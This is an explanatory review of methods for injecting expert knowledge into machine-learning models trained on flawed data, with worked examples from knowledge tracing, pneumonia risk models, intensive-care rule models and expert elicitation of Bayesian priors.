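# Adding expert knowledge to models trained on noisy, biased or sparse data: methods, evidence and limits

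## What expert knowledge can add when training data are flawed

In machine learning, programs learn to predict or classify from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. The resulting model reproduces the faults in its examples as well as their patterns. Specialists such as teachers, clinicians and hydrologists often know facts about their field that are missing from the examples or wrong in them, and researchers have developed many ways to put these facts into a model alongside the data. Names for this practice include informed machine learning, knowledge-guided machine learning and, when it combines logical rules with neural networks, neural-symbolic AI.

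### Fitting a model and adding knowledge to it

In supervised learning, each training example pairs an input with a label, the output the model should give. The input might be a pupil's past answers, and the label whether the next answer was right. *Symbolic Knowledge Extraction and Injection with Sub-symbolic Predictors* (Ciatto, Sabbatini and colleagues, 2025) describes the task as approximating an unknown function from a sample of such pairs. The developer first chooses a structure, in effect a formula with many adjustable numbers called parameters. One such structure is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple connected units and may have millions of parameters. A loss function measures how far the model's outputs are from the labels, and a training algorithm adjusts the parameters step by step to reduce this loss. The procedure has no way to distinguish true labels from false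 ones, so the loss falls just as much when the model reproduces a marking error as when it reproduces a correct mark.

Expert knowledge means what people who know a field can state about it independently of the training data. Injection means putting that knowledge into a model in explicit form, before, during or after training. This is close to informed machine learning, which von Rueden, Mayer and colleagues (2019) define in *Informed Machine Learning* as learning from data together with prior knowledge that comes from an independent source, is formally represented and enters the learning process explicitly.

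Each of those conditions excludes some knowledge. A rule that an analyst derives from the training records does not come from an independent source, and it carries the records' errors. A teacher's remark that fractions are hard for pupils who cannot yet divide has no formal representation until someone turns it into a number, a rule or a diagram of which skills depend on which. Every modelling project also draws on some tacit know-how, for instance when an engineer chooses the inputs, but von Rueden and colleagues count that as conventional machine learning because the know-how is mixed in with the other design choices.

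Authors use these terms differently. In *A Review of Some Techniques for Inclusion of Domain-Knowledge*, Dash, Chitlangia and colleagues (2021) found no accepted definition of "domain knowledge" beyond information about the problem. Von Rueden and colleagues use "expert knowledge" only for informal knowledge gained from experience, and treat scientific laws separately. The wider sense above includes both a hydrologist's equations and a teacher's hunch. Ciatto and colleagues, who reviewed 117 methods for injecting knowledge into models, exclude free text because they require knowledge to be in a language that both people and computers can interpret, such as logic.

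### Noise, bias and sparsity

Suppose 70% of pupils can answer a certain question, and a developer wants to estimate this share from marked scripts. The answer key accepts only "0.5", so the 20% of pupils who write "1/2", which is equally right, lose the mark. The recorded share is then 50%.

Random noise consists of errors that average out as more data come in. One group of 100 pupils will contain more strong pupils than another, so the recorded share varies between groups. The typical size of this error is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the recorded share and n is the number of pupils. When p is 0.5, the error is √(0.5 × 0.5/100) = 0.05, or 5 percentage points, for 100 pupils and 0.5 percentage points for 10,000.

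Systematic bias is error in a consistent direction, so it does not average out as the sample grows. The key's 20-point error is as large with 10,000 pupils as with 100. The expected squared error of the estimate is the squared bias plus the variance, here 0.2² + 0.25/n for n pupils, so increasing the sample from 100 to 10,000 reduces the typical total error only from 20.6 points to 20.0. More data also make the wrong answer look more certain. The usual 95% interval narrows from about 40–60% with 100 pupils to 49–51% with 10,000, and neither interval contains the true value.

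Data are sparse when there are too few examples, overall or for some group or situation, to determine the model's answer. If four of the 10,000 pupils sit the test in Braille, the random error for those four is about 25 points, no matter how large the whole data set is.

The distinction between random and systematic error also matters beyond averages. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) applies it to labels that language models assign to texts. Random error weakens the relationships a later analysis can detect, while systematic error can produce misleading conclusions even in large samples. For classifiers, *A Comparative Analysis of Influence Signals for Data Debugging* (2025) contrasts uniform noise, where a wrong label is equally likely to be any of the other classes, with noise that favours one class. Robust models tolerate uniform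 noise, but noise that favours one class can reduce test accuracy by up to about 20% when it affects 20% of the labels, a figure the paper takes from Oyen and colleagues (2022).

Bias is also the hardest flaw to detect from the data alone. Manoj, Aiyer and colleagues (2026), in *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value*, used software to collect published measurements of crystals that bend light differently under a voltage. Of 112 values that the software had accepted from three benchmark papers, 30 were defective. Simple checks caught 21 of these without correct values for comparison, mostly by applying symmetry rules that forbid certain values in certain crystals. Comparing papers with one another is a weaker safeguard because later papers copy errors from earlier ones, so the most commonly reported value can be wrong.

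A model can make mistakes even when every label in its training data is correct. A spurious correlation is a link between a feature (one of the model's inputs) and the label that holds in the training data for an incidental reason. For example, pupils may do better in the evening because their teacher sets easy revision as homework, so time of day predicts right answers in that class but not elsewhere. A hidden confounder is an unrecorded factor that affects both a feature and the outcome. A parent who helps with homework may increase both the time a child spends on it and the child's marks, and a model trained only on time and marks will attribute the higher marks to the time. Bielski (2025) points out in *Addressing Low-Quality Domain Knowledge in Knowledge-Guided Machine Learning* that sparse data make such mistakes more likely, because routine situations fill the records of most technical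 systems while rare and critical ones hardly appear.

### Knowledge tracing

Models of learners show all of these problems at once. Knowledge tracing uses a learner's past answers to predict their next answers, and so their mastery of skills. Tutoring software can use these predictions to choose the next exercise. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) follows the standard formulation, in which the model receives the question, skill and result of each past exercise, in order, and returns the probability that the learner will get the next question right.

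Bayesian knowledge tracing, the classic method, needs only four parameters for a skill. *FoundationalASSIST* (2026) lists them as initial knowledge, learning rate, guess probability and slip probability. If m is the current probability that the pupil has mastered the skill, s the chance of a slip and g the chance of a lucky guess, the probability of a right answer is

m(1 − s) + (1 − m)g.

With m = 0.6, s = 0.1 and g = 0.25, the formula gives 0.64. Even before it is fitted to data, the formula contains a good deal of expert knowledge, including the crude assumption that a pupil either has a skill or lacks it. Deep knowledge tracing replaces the formula with a neural network that learns patterns from the answer sequences. The network often predicts better, but it has fewer built-in assumptions to stop it from learning patterns that are accidents of the data.

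The data set used in *Neural-Symbolic Knowledge Tracing* (Hooshyar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows how sparse records of pupils' work can be. It holds 21,471 attempts at mathematics exercises by 167 Estonian sixth-graders in September 2021. Half of the pupils made 46 attempts or fewer and a quarter made five or fewer, while one made 1,437. The researchers chose to label scores in the lowest quarter of the distribution "incorrect" and the rest "correct", so about 75% of the attempts count as correct. Such an imbalance can make a model look better than it is. The paper cites work by Cui and colleagues (2024) in which deep knowledge tracing models did substantially worse once the test data held a balanced mix of right and wrong answers, apparently because the models had relied in part on how common right answers were.

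### Where knowledge enters

Expert knowledge can restrict a model more or less strictly. A prior is a belief about a quantity, stated before anyone has seen the data and weighted so that the data can override it. A hard constraint is a condition that the model's construction makes impossible to violate. A soft constraint is a condition that the model can violate, but training penalizes violations.

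There are four places where knowledge can enter, which von Rueden and colleagues call the training data, the hypothesis set, the learning algorithm and the final hypothesis. In plainer words:

| Entry point | What changes | Example from a learner model |
|---|---|---|
| Data and labels | The examples themselves | A teacher adds "1/2" to the answer key and re-marks the scripts |
| Structure | The range of models that training can choose from | The formula has separate terms for guesses and slips |
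| Training objective | The loss that training brings down | The loss rises when predicted mastery drops after a right answer |
| Correction after training | The outputs of the finished model | A teacher overrides a prediction that contradicts what she knows of the pupil |

Most of the papers that von Rueden and colleagues surveyed used the two middle routes. Their general form for a training objective with knowledge in it has three terms:

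λ₁ Σ L(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) + λ₂ R(f) + λ₃ K(f(xᵢ), xᵢ)

Here f is the model, xᵢ is an input and yᵢ is its label. L is the ordinary loss, R is a penalty that usually discourages needlessly complicated models, and K measures how badly the outputs break the expert's rule. The three λs weight the terms. One of their examples comes from lakes, where deeper water is never less dense than the water above it. K can be zero when a predicted density profile obeys this rule and grow with the size of any violation.

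The label yᵢ does not appear in K, so the rule can be checked at depths where density has not been measured. K can therefore guide the model where there are no sensors, and a faulty reading does not alter it. A faulty reading still affects L, where it can conflict with the rule, and the outcome then depends on the weights. *Informed Machine Learning with Knowledge Landmarks* (2026) uses a similar balance for approximate knowledge, such as a broad statement of which outputs tend to go with which inputs, and reports that this helped prediction outside the measured region.

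A developer can make the lake rule a hard constraint by building a network whose predicted densities cannot decrease with depth. *Knowledge Integration in Differentiable Models* (2026) describes the strongest version, in which the exact governing equations are part of the model, so every candidate considered during training obeys them. If one of those equations is wrong, no amount of data can correct it.

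Correction after training can be done without access to the training process. Von Rueden and colleagues describe it mainly as a check that discards or flags outputs that conflict with known limits. *Explainable Machine Learning with Prior Knowledge* (Beckh, Müller and colleagues, 2021) also includes altering the outputs.

### Telling whether a model is right

Many of the comparisons between models with and without expert knowledge use AUC ("area under the curve"), the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Researchers prefer AUC to accuracy when one outcome is much more common than the other. On the Estonian data, for example, a model that always predicted "correct" would be right for about 75% of attempts but have an AUC of only 0.5. But because AUC depends only on the order of the predictions,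 subtracting 20 percentage points from every predicted probability leaves it unchanged, so researchers cannot use it to detect a bias that lowers all predictions equally.

The choice of test data matters at least as much. Developers usually hold back part of their data for testing. Hooshyar and colleagues divided theirs by pupil, so no pupil in the test data was also in the training data, though all of them had used the same platform in the same month. With such a split, a faulty answer key produces the same errors in both parts, and a model that reproduces those errors is scored as correct. An external test set, which comes from a different place, time or population than the training data, can expose a local fault or a spurious correlation, provided that its own labels do not share the problem.

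### Which flaws knowledge can repair

A piece of expert knowledge may repair some of the three flaws but not others. More data would also reduce the effect of random noise, so the value of knowledge there depends on how much those data would cost. Knowledge can help more when data are sparse. There may never be more than four pupils who sit the test in Braille, for example, and a teacher's experience of similar pupils may be the best information that exists. Knowledge can also make a model less accurate, and Bielski describes cases in which it did so because it was wrong or had been compiled for another purpose.

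Systematic bias is difficult to correct with expert knowledge. A prior can pull the estimate back towards 70%, but 10,000 faulty marks will outweigh a weak prior. A model can also satisfy a rule while assigning the wrong meanings to its concepts, a failure known as a reasoning shortcut. Whether the knowledge helps depends largely on whether it can be applied without relying on the faulty data. One of the rules that Hooshyar and colleagues added to their model treats three wrong answers on the same skill as a sign that the pupil has not mastered it. The rule comes from teaching practice rather than the data, but it acts on recorded answers. Under the faulty key, a pupil who writes "1/2" three times would trigger the rule, which would reinforce the marking error. The remedy here is to correct the key, which requires someone who has looked at the pupils' scripts as well as their marks.

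## Asking experts to check what a model has learned

An expert can correct a model's error only after someone has found it. In the mid-1990s, a research project trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. One kind consisted of readable rules, one of which gave patients with a history of asthma a lower risk of death than other patients. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) explain in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that their risk of dying fell below average. Without hospital care their risk is much higher than average, but hospitals that used this rule to decide admissions would have sent them home.

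The inputs covered each patient's history, physical examination, blood tests and chest X-ray but not the treatment that followed. As a result, the model learned the treatment's benefit as if it were an effect of asthma, even though all the labels were correct.

Neural networks were the most accurate models in the project, with an AUC of 0.86 on one data set, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that gives each input a single weight. The researchers still judged the networks too risky to try on patients. They knew how to fix the asthma error, for example by retraining without asthmatic patients, but the networks had probably learned other dangerous patterns that nobody could find by inspecting them. For instance, pregnant women may also receive prompt and aggressive care, so a network could learn that pregnancy lowers risk. The researchers chose logistic regression instead.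 That model had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but they could see the weight for asthma and change it.

### Editing a readable model

Caruana and colleagues later returned to the pneumonia data with a model that is almost as readable as logistic regression but can follow curves. It has the form

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here E[y] is the predicted probability of death, and g converts it to log odds, a scale on which contributions can be added. β₀ is a baseline, each fⱼ gives how much one input raises or lowers the risk, and each fᵢⱼ does the same for a pair of inputs. A clinician can view each fⱼ as a graph. The researchers used records of 14,199 patients, about 11% of whom had died. The model's AUC was 0.858, against 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for a random forest, which averages many decision trees, so on these data the readable model was no less accurate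 than either.

This model also learned that asthma lowers risk. An expert can delete the asthma graph or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. Each graph averages zero over the training patients, so deleting one leaves the average risk score unchanged. Redrawing is harder because the expert has to decide how dangerous pneumonia is for an asthmatic patient at home, and the data contain little information about that.

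The graphs exposed other problems. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both appeared to lower the risk. Caruana and colleagues suspect this has the same cause as the asthma effect. The heart-rate graph had an odd shape because 91% of patients had a recorded rate of zero and nobody had a rate between 40 and 120. Hospital staff had apparently entered normal rates as zero.

An edit may not remove the whole effect, because inputs can be correlated. Caruana and colleagues warn that adding or removing an input and then retraining will change the graphs of the inputs correlated with it. If a developer deleted the asthma column and retrained the model, some of asthma's apparent protective effect could reappear in the graphs for wheezing or chronic lung disease.

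Whether the model needs editing depends on its use. In a later lecture, *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) describes the unedited model as correct for a health insurer, which wants to know how many patients will die given the care they normally receive. Under that care, asthmatic patients do die less often. But the model needs repair before doctors use it to choose treatment. A test on patients from the same hospitals cannot show this, because those patients also received the usual care. The edited model would probably score slightly worse than the original on such a test.

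### Why experts judge rules instead of writing them

Experts can check a few dozen graphs, but large models have far more. Caruana and colleagues built a second model, which predicted hospital readmission from 3,956 inputs, and examined its predictions for three patients instead of going through the whole model.

Experts could instead write the rules themselves, as they did for the expert systems of the 1980s. Trojan, Laurenzi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards an early warning system for monitoring of cancer patients*, tried this to predict unplanned consultations and hospital stays from 16,670 daily diary entries, in which 214 patients reported symptoms through a phone app. Working without the data, an expert wrote seven warning conditions, such as burning during urination, or chest pain in a patient whose diagnosis mentioned nicotine abuse, but these conditions predicted none of the recorded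 events.

A rule-learning program then extracted seven rules from the diaries, and two experienced oncologists reviewed them. They understood the rules easily, judged all but one reasonable and useful, and proposed changes, such as also requiring nausea, fatigue or pain in a rule about low wellbeing. The learned rules were also weak. On held-out patients, rules from the same program caught 6 of 32 critical entries and raised 122 false alarms. The study suggests that experts find it easier to judge a specific rule than to write one with the right thresholds. But only one expert wrote the conditions and there were only 54 events, so it cannot show that experts generally fail at this task.

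### Expert-augmented machine learning

*Expert-Augmented Machine Learning* (Gennatas, Friedman and colleagues, 2019) turned this kind of judging into a short questionnaire. The procedure first uses gradient boosting to build many small decision trees in sequence, each correcting errors left by earlier trees. Each tree sorts patients by yes-or-no questions, so a path through it is a rule, such as "older than 75, systolic blood pressure below 80 and coma score below 10". For patient i and rule k, rᵢₖ is 1 if the patient meets all the rule's conditions and 0 otherwise.

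Boosting produced about 2,000 rules in the original study, too many for anyone to review. A second method, LASSO, selects among them. It predicts each patient's outcome yᵢ from a weighted sum of the rules and chooses the weights cₖ that minimize

Σ L(yᵢ, c₀ + Σ cₖrᵢₖ) + λ Σ |cₖ|

L is the ordinary loss, and the second term is a penalty on the weights. A rule that does not reduce the loss enough to offset its penalty gets a weight of exactly zero and is dropped. Typically about one rule in ten is kept. An existing method, RuleFit, already combined boosting and LASSO, and Gennatas and colleagues added expert input.

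Each surviving rule defines a subgroup of patients. Clinicians see the subgroup's typical values and ranges, then rate on a five-point scale how likely its members are to die compared with patients in general. They do not see how many members died, so the outcomes cannot influence their ratings. The analyst then ranks the rules twice, once by the clinicians' average rating and once by the actual death rate. The difference between a rule's two ranks, ΔRₖ, measures how much the clinicians and the data disagree about that rule.

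Finally, the analyst fits the weights again. A "hard" version of the method discards every rule whose gap exceeds a chosen limit. A "soft" version keeps all the rules but charges more for weight on the disputed ones, for example by minimizing

Σ L(yᵢ, c₀ + Σ cₖrᵢₖ) + λ Σ (|ΔRₖ| / sₖ) |cₖ|

where sₖ is the standard deviation of the clinicians' ratings of rule k. The charge increases with the gap and decreases when the clinicians disagree among themselves. The value of λ determines how far they can overrule the data. At zero their ratings have no effect, and at a very high value only rules without any gap remain.

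In von Rueden and colleagues' general training objective, the clinicians' knowledge would enter through R, the penalty on complicated models. The procedure can make the model ignore a rule but cannot reverse it. With the pneumonia data, it could remove the rule that asthma lowers risk, but it could not teach the model that asthma raises risk.

### What the clinicians found in the intensive-care data

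Gennatas and colleagues tested the procedure on MIMIC, a public database of intensive-care patients at a Boston hospital. They predicted death in hospital from 17 inputs, including age, heart rate and blood tests, using 24,508 cases from 2001 to 2008. RuleFit selected 126 rules. Fifteen clinicians at the University of California, San Francisco, rated all of them, taking 41 minutes on average, or about 20 seconds per rule. Their ratings broadly matched the data. When the researchers sorted the rules into five groups, from lowest to highest rated risk, actual mortality rose from each group to the next.

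The researchers then investigated the rules with the largest gaps. One of these rules covered patients with low scores on the Glasgow Coma Scale, who had died less often than the clinicians expected. The scale runs from 3, for a patient who does not respond, to 15. The database managers confirmed that they had assigned a score of 3 to every patient on a breathing tube. Such patients are usually unresponsive because of sedation, not brain damage.

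The original data did not record who had a tube, so the researchers reconstructed this from a later release. Of the 1,236 patients without a tube who scored below 8, 28% died, compared with 19% of the 6,493 patients with a tube. Because the second group is five times as large, the combined death rate is only about 20%. A model that cannot tell the groups apart will underestimate the danger to a patient whose low score is genuine.

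The tube was also the hidden confounder when the clinicians and the model disagreed about oxygen. Doctors divide the oxygen pressure in a patient's blood by the share of oxygen in the air the patient breathes, and a high ratio means that the lungs are working well. The clinicians therefore rated patients with high ratios as low-risk, but more of them had died than this rating implied. The ratio was missing for 54% of patients, and their records contained the average, 332.60, instead. About 60% of the patients with measured ratios had a tube, compared with about 6% of those with missing ones. A rule that selected ratios above 336.67 excluded everyone with the filled-in average, so most of the patients it selected had tubes. Among patients above that threshold, 13% of those with a tube died, compared with 4.6% of those without. The clinicians were right about the physiology, but the model was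 using a high ratio as a sign that the patient had a tube.

In other cases the clinicians were probably wrong. They underrated the danger of high blood urea nitrogen, which can indicate failing kidneys, and high bilirubin, which can indicate a failing liver, although both have known links to mortality. They also rated old patients as high-risk even when their other measurements were good, but the death rates did not support this.

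### Losses on familiar data, gains on later data

To find out whether the ratings improved predictions, Gennatas and colleagues trained models on 70% of the 2001–2008 records and tested them on three sets: the remaining 30%; the same patients after the database team had reprocessed the raw records, which changed the distribution of some inputs; and new patients from 2008 to 2012. Dropping disputed rules reduced the AUC on the remaining 30%, as one would expect, because LASSO had selected those rules for their usefulness in the same body of data. It increased the AUC on the other two sets. Dropping too many rules undid the benefit, and performance fell when only the 53 least disputed rules were left. The soft version gave similar results.

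Models without the most disputed rules also needed fewer training patients. Their performance on the later release levelled off at about 400 patients, compared with 800 for models with all 126 rules. With 6,400 patients they still performed better (p ≈ 0.001), though the p-value does not indicate by how much. The reduction in data is smaller than it looks, because the researchers had already used the full data set to produce the rules and the death rates for the ranking. The advantage disappeared when they both trained and tested the models on the later release.

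A developer must choose λ, or the number of rules to drop, by trying several values on a validation set. If that set resembles the training data and is large enough, the best value of λ will be zero, and the clinicians' work will have no effect. Gennatas and colleagues therefore recommend separate training, validation and test sets, ideally from different institutions, although all the patients in their own study came from one hospital.

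### The paediatric study

In *Expert-augmented machine learning for predicting extubation readiness*, Digitale, Franzon and colleagues (2025) used data from two hospitals in the same academic health system to test the method for predicting when a child in intensive care could successfully come off a breathing tube. Their data covered 1,436 intubations, divided into four-hour windows, and the model predicted the child's status 12 hours after each window. They trained it on 80% of the data from one hospital's unit, kept the other 20% as an internal test set and used data from the second hospital's unit as an external test set. RuleFit selected 46 rules, which 25 doctors, nurses and respiratory therapists rated in a median time of about 20 minutes.

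Because the gap is divided by sₖ, a rule with a smaller gap can have a higher penalty score. One rule had a gap of nine places, but the clinicians were nearly unanimous about it (s = 0.29), so its penalty score was 31. Another had a gap of 22 places, but the clinicians' ratings varied widely (s = 1.06), so its score was 21.

The table gives the AUC of each version, with the change from plain RuleFit, calculated before rounding, and its 95% interval.

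| Version | Internal AUC | Change | External AUC | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RuleFit, no expert input | 0.817 | – | 0.791 | – |
| Soft penalty | 0.812 | −0.005 (−0.013 to 0.003) | 0.796 | 0.005 (−0.002 to 0.011) |
| 1 rule dropped | 0.814 | −0.003 (−0.008 to 0.002) | 0.797 | 0.006 (0.001 to 0.011) |
| 3 rules dropped | 0.814 | −0.003 (−0.009 to 0.003) | 0.799 | 0.007 (0.002 to 0.013) |
| 5 rules dropped | 0.813 | −0.004 (−0.011 to 0.003) | 0.797 | 0.006 (0.0004 to 0.012) |
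| 7 rules dropped | 0.810 | −0.008 (−0.015 to −0.001) | 0.797 | 0.006 (−0.0004 to 0.012) |
| 10 rules dropped | 0.808 | −0.009 (−0.016 to −0.002) | 0.795 | 0.003 (−0.003 to 0.010) |
| 11 rules dropped | 0.808 | −0.009 (−0.016 to −0.002) | 0.796 | 0.004 (−0.002 to 0.011) |

As in the original study, dropping rules made the model worse on familiar data and better elsewhere, and dropping too many reduced the benefit. But the gain was only 0.007, which means that the model ranks about seven more pairs in every 1,000 correctly. Digitale and colleagues consider this unlikely to be clinically meaningful. They had no third data set for choosing how many rules to drop, so they reported every version. Picking the best of the seven versions on the external test set makes the method look slightly better than it is.

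The versions with expert input also lost less AUC between the two hospitals, 0.013 to 0.017 compared with 0.026 for plain RuleFit. Much of this difference can come from a lower AUC at the first hospital. With 11 rules dropped, the AUC was 0.009 lower at the first hospital and 0.004 higher at the second, so the loss at the first accounted for about two thirds of the apparent improvement.

Removing a single rule produced 0.006 of the 0.007 gain at the other hospital. The rule described lightly sedated children who had typically been on the tube for only 12 hours. In the training data, none of the windows that matched the rule led to successful removal 12 hours later, so it ranked lowest of the 46 rules for chance of success. The clinicians ranked it fourth highest. The success rate for matching windows was 20% in the internal test set and 40% at the other hospital, so the zero in the training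 data was a poor guide. Yet Digitale and colleagues suspect that the 12-hour figure misled the clinicians, who may have taken it to mean that the child was ready to come off the tube. Dropping the rule may therefore have helped even if the clinicians had misunderstood it.

### Letting experts rewrite the rules

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Augmented Prediction of Circulatory and Respiratory Instability*, gave clinicians a larger role. Their system warns of dangerous drops in blood pressure or blood oxygen up to three hours ahead. They trained a random forest on second-by-second readings from 1,702 patients at a hospital in Guangzhou and extracted 3,198 rules, which LASSO reduced to 389. Three experts then scored every rule for plausibility. The researchers removed a rule only if it had the lowest possible expert score and was in the bottom third for accuracy, so the experts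 could not veto a rule that worked well.

This left 180 rules. For each one, a panel of 15 experts saw the patients who had triggered it and the readings from the three hours before. The experts could change the rule's conditions or add new ones, and they settled disagreements by majority vote. A computer search then readjusted the numerical thresholds.

Wang and colleagues compared the systems by F1 score, the harmonic mean of the share of alerts that are correct and the share of events that the system catches. On test patients from the same hospital, F1 rose from 0.48 for the original rules to 0.52 after LASSO and 0.56 after the expert stage. On 4,177 patients from MIMIC, the final system scored 0.53, compared with 0.48 for the random forest with an alarm threshold tuned for F1.

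This gain is more substantial than the one in the paediatric study, though F1 and AUC are not directly comparable. On the MIMIC patients, however, the final system caught fewer events than the tuned forest (1,045 of 2,529, compared with 1,109) and gave less warning (a median of 20 minutes, compared with 40). Its higher F1 therefore reflects fewer false alarms. More than 70% of its alerts were correct, and it issued about one alert per patient every 20 hours, which may suit a busy ward.

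It is unclear how much of the improvement came from the experts, because the threshold search followed their edits and the published scores reflect both. The search may also explain why performance on the hospital's own patients did not fall, whereas it did in the other two studies. Clinicians had also judged which episodes counted as events, so the rules and the labels may reflect some of the same assumptions.

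### When experts and data disagree

Expert-augmented machine learning penalizes the model for every gap between the clinicians' ratings and the data, whichever is wrong. The penalty was appropriate for the miscoded coma scores but harmful for urea and bilirubin, where the data agreed with established medical knowledge and the clinicians did not. Several of the urea and bilirubin rules were among the most disputed, so the hard version would discard them early. Dividing by the spread of the ratings does not protect against a mistake that most clinicians share, because their agreement narrows the spread and makes the penalty larger.

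The disagreement about old patients is harder to resolve. The clinicians may overestimate the risk that comes with age. But if doctors expect old patients to die, they may treat them more intensively or admit only the fitter ones to intensive care. Either practice could produce the same low death rates, as aggressive treatment did for asthma. Gennatas and colleagues call for research into whether perceived risk influences treatment.

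Agreement between the ratings and the data can also mislead. In the paediatric study, the outcome mostly records when clinicians decided to remove a tube, as Digitale and colleagues acknowledge. So when the ratings match the data, clinicians are partly agreeing with their colleagues' decisions, and a habit shared by both groups would produce no gap.

The gaps are more useful for deciding what to investigate. Gennatas and colleagues settled the dispute about coma scores by asking the database's managers how they had coded the scores and reconstructing which patients had tubes. With that information, a developer can add whether a patient had a tube as an input, so that a model can learn the separate death rates of 28% and 19%. Penalizing the disputed rules would only make the model rely less on the coma score, even for patients whose score is accurate.

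## Collecting experts' judgements and turning them into priors

The clinicians in the intensive-care studies rated rules that a program had already extracted from patient records. Analysts can also ask experts, before fitting a model, to estimate a quantity directly, such as the share of pupils who will answer a question correctly. Statisticians call this elicitation. To turn the estimate into a prior, the analyst must also find out how sure the experts are of it.

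### How a structured elicitation works

If an analyst simply asks a group of experts for a number, the group may settle on whatever its most senior member says first. Researchers have designed structured protocols to reduce such biases. In *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols*, Soares, Colson and colleagues compare five of them for healthcare decisions, including the IDEA protocol, the Sheffield framework and Cooke's classical method.

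Hemming describes the IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate") in *The IDEA Protocol and performance weighting for expert elicitation*. Suppose eight teachers are estimating the share of pupils who can answer a question. Each teacher first studies the question alone and privately gives four numbers: the lowest plausible share, the highest plausible share, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies between the two limits. Asking for the limits first discourages people from choosing a best guess and drawing a narrow range around it. The organizer pools the estimates and shows the teachers how theirs compare. A facilitator then leads a discussion, in which someone might mention that half the pupils have not yet covered decimals. Finally, each teacher gives a second anonymous estimate, and the organizer combines these, usually by averaging.

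*Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* describes a trial in which 76 participants, randomly divided into eight groups, estimated 14 future events on the Great Barrier Reef. The researchers could later compare the estimates with what happened, and they report that the protocol improved the judgements.

In the Sheffield framework, experts also give individual judgements before discussing them, but the group must then agree on a single answer. According to the summary in *Exploiting LLMs for Automatic Hypothesis Assessment via a Logit-Based Calibrated Prior* (2025), the experts receive training beforehand, and the analyst fits a probability distribution to their agreed judgement.

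Cooke's method combines experts' answers by formula, giving more weight to experts who have judged their own uncertainty well. Besides the questions of interest, the experts answer calibration questions from their field whose answers only the analyst knows. For every question, they give a median and a range that should contain the truth 90% of the time. With 20 calibration questions, a well-calibrated expert's ranges would contain about 18 of the true values. An expert whose ranges contain only 10 is overconfident and receives little or no weight. Among well-calibrated experts, those with narrower ranges receive more weight.

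These procedures take time. In a Delphi study, an older method, experts revise anonymous estimates after seeing a summary of everyone's reasoning. Lorenz and Fritz (2026) write in *Scalable Delphi* that a three-round study takes three to four months. Few schools could spend that long on every skill in a mathematics course.

### How accurate the judgements are

Expert panels can disagree even when the procedure is careful. Lorenz and Fritz re-examined a study by Murray and colleagues (2025) in which two panels of security experts estimated how likely attackers with AI help were to develop working malware. The panels' estimates differed by 16.6 percentage points on average. Nobody knows the true probabilities, but at least one panel must have been off by at least 8.3 points on average.

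Teachers' accuracy is easier to measure because researchers can compare their judgements with test results. *Teachers' judgment accuracy* (Kaufmann, 2024) combined 122 studies covering 85,878 pupils and found an average correlation of 0.58 between teachers' judgements and test scores. If judgements and scores both follow a bell curve, this means a teacher puts two randomly chosen pupils in the same order as the test about 70% of the time. The correlation was almost the same for mathematics (0.59) and language (0.60). The average correlation rose to 0.65 after Kaufmann corrected for random measurement error in both the judgements and the tests.

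Results vary a good deal between studies. *Absolute and Relative Judgment Accuracy* reports that correlations ranged from −0.03 to 0.84 in a 2012 review of 75 studies. Some of this variation depends on how researchers ask the question. Kaufmann notes that, in the same review, teachers were more accurate when they knew which test they were predicting and when they made specific predictions instead of general ratings. Teachers also judge achievement more accurately than general cognitive ability. For cognitive ability, *What Do Teachers Think About Their Students' Inclusion?* cites an average correlation of 0.43 across 33 studies.

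Correlation, like AUC, ignores a constant error, so a correlation of 0.58 does not show that a teacher's estimate of 70% is close to the truth. Knowledge tracing also needs a judgement about each skill, whereas most of these studies asked for one overall judgement per pupil. *Teachers' monitoring of students' text comprehension* points out that such studies cannot show whether teachers know which material a particular pupil has learned well. If the test has a faulty answer key, an accurate teacher will also appear wrong.

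### From a judgement to a prior

Suppose a teacher expects 70% of pupils to answer a question correctly and is 80% sure that the share lies between 57% and 82%. For a share, the usual prior is a Beta distribution, which has two parameters, a and b. Its mean is a/(a + b), and a + b acts as the number of pupils that the judgement is worth. If m is the mean and s the standard deviation, then

a + b = m(1 − m)/s² − 1

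The teacher's range corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.1, so a + b = 0.21/0.01 − 1 = 20. This gives Beta(14, 6), as if the teacher had already seen 14 right answers and 6 wrong ones.

Overconfidence greatly increases this weight. If the teacher had given a range half as wide, the standard deviation would be 0.05 and the judgement would carry the same weight as 83 pupils. A prior with the right mean can still do harm if its range is too narrow, because data that ought to change it will have too little effect.

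Updating the prior only requires counting. If k of the next n pupils answer correctly, the new distribution is Beta(14 + k, 6 + n − k), and the estimate is its mean:

(14 + k)/(20 + n)

Suppose the records come from the faulty answer key, which reduces the true share of 70% to a recorded 50%. After 10 pupils the estimate is 19/30 = 0.633, so the teacher's judgement has removed about two thirds of the error. After 1,000 pupils the estimate is 514/1,020 = 0.504, and the judgement has almost no effect. A heavier prior would only delay this loss of effect, and if the teacher were wrong, it would delay the correction just as much.

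### Knowing how the records go wrong

The teacher could instead tell the analyst what is wrong with the key. Of the 70% of pupils who answer correctly, 20 percentage points lose the mark, so the key rejects 20/70, or 28.6%, of right answers. If it never accepts a wrong answer, then

recorded share = true share × (1 − 0.286)

and the true share is 0.5/0.714 = 0.70. The table compares the two kinds of knowledge when exactly half of the recorded answers are right.

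| Pupils | Estimate with the teacher's prior | Estimate corrected for the key | Typical random error of the corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.633 | 0.70 | 0.22 |
| 100 | 0.533 | 0.70 | 0.07 |
| 1,000 | 0.504 | 0.70 | 0.02 |
| 10,000 | 0.500 | 0.70 | 0.007 |

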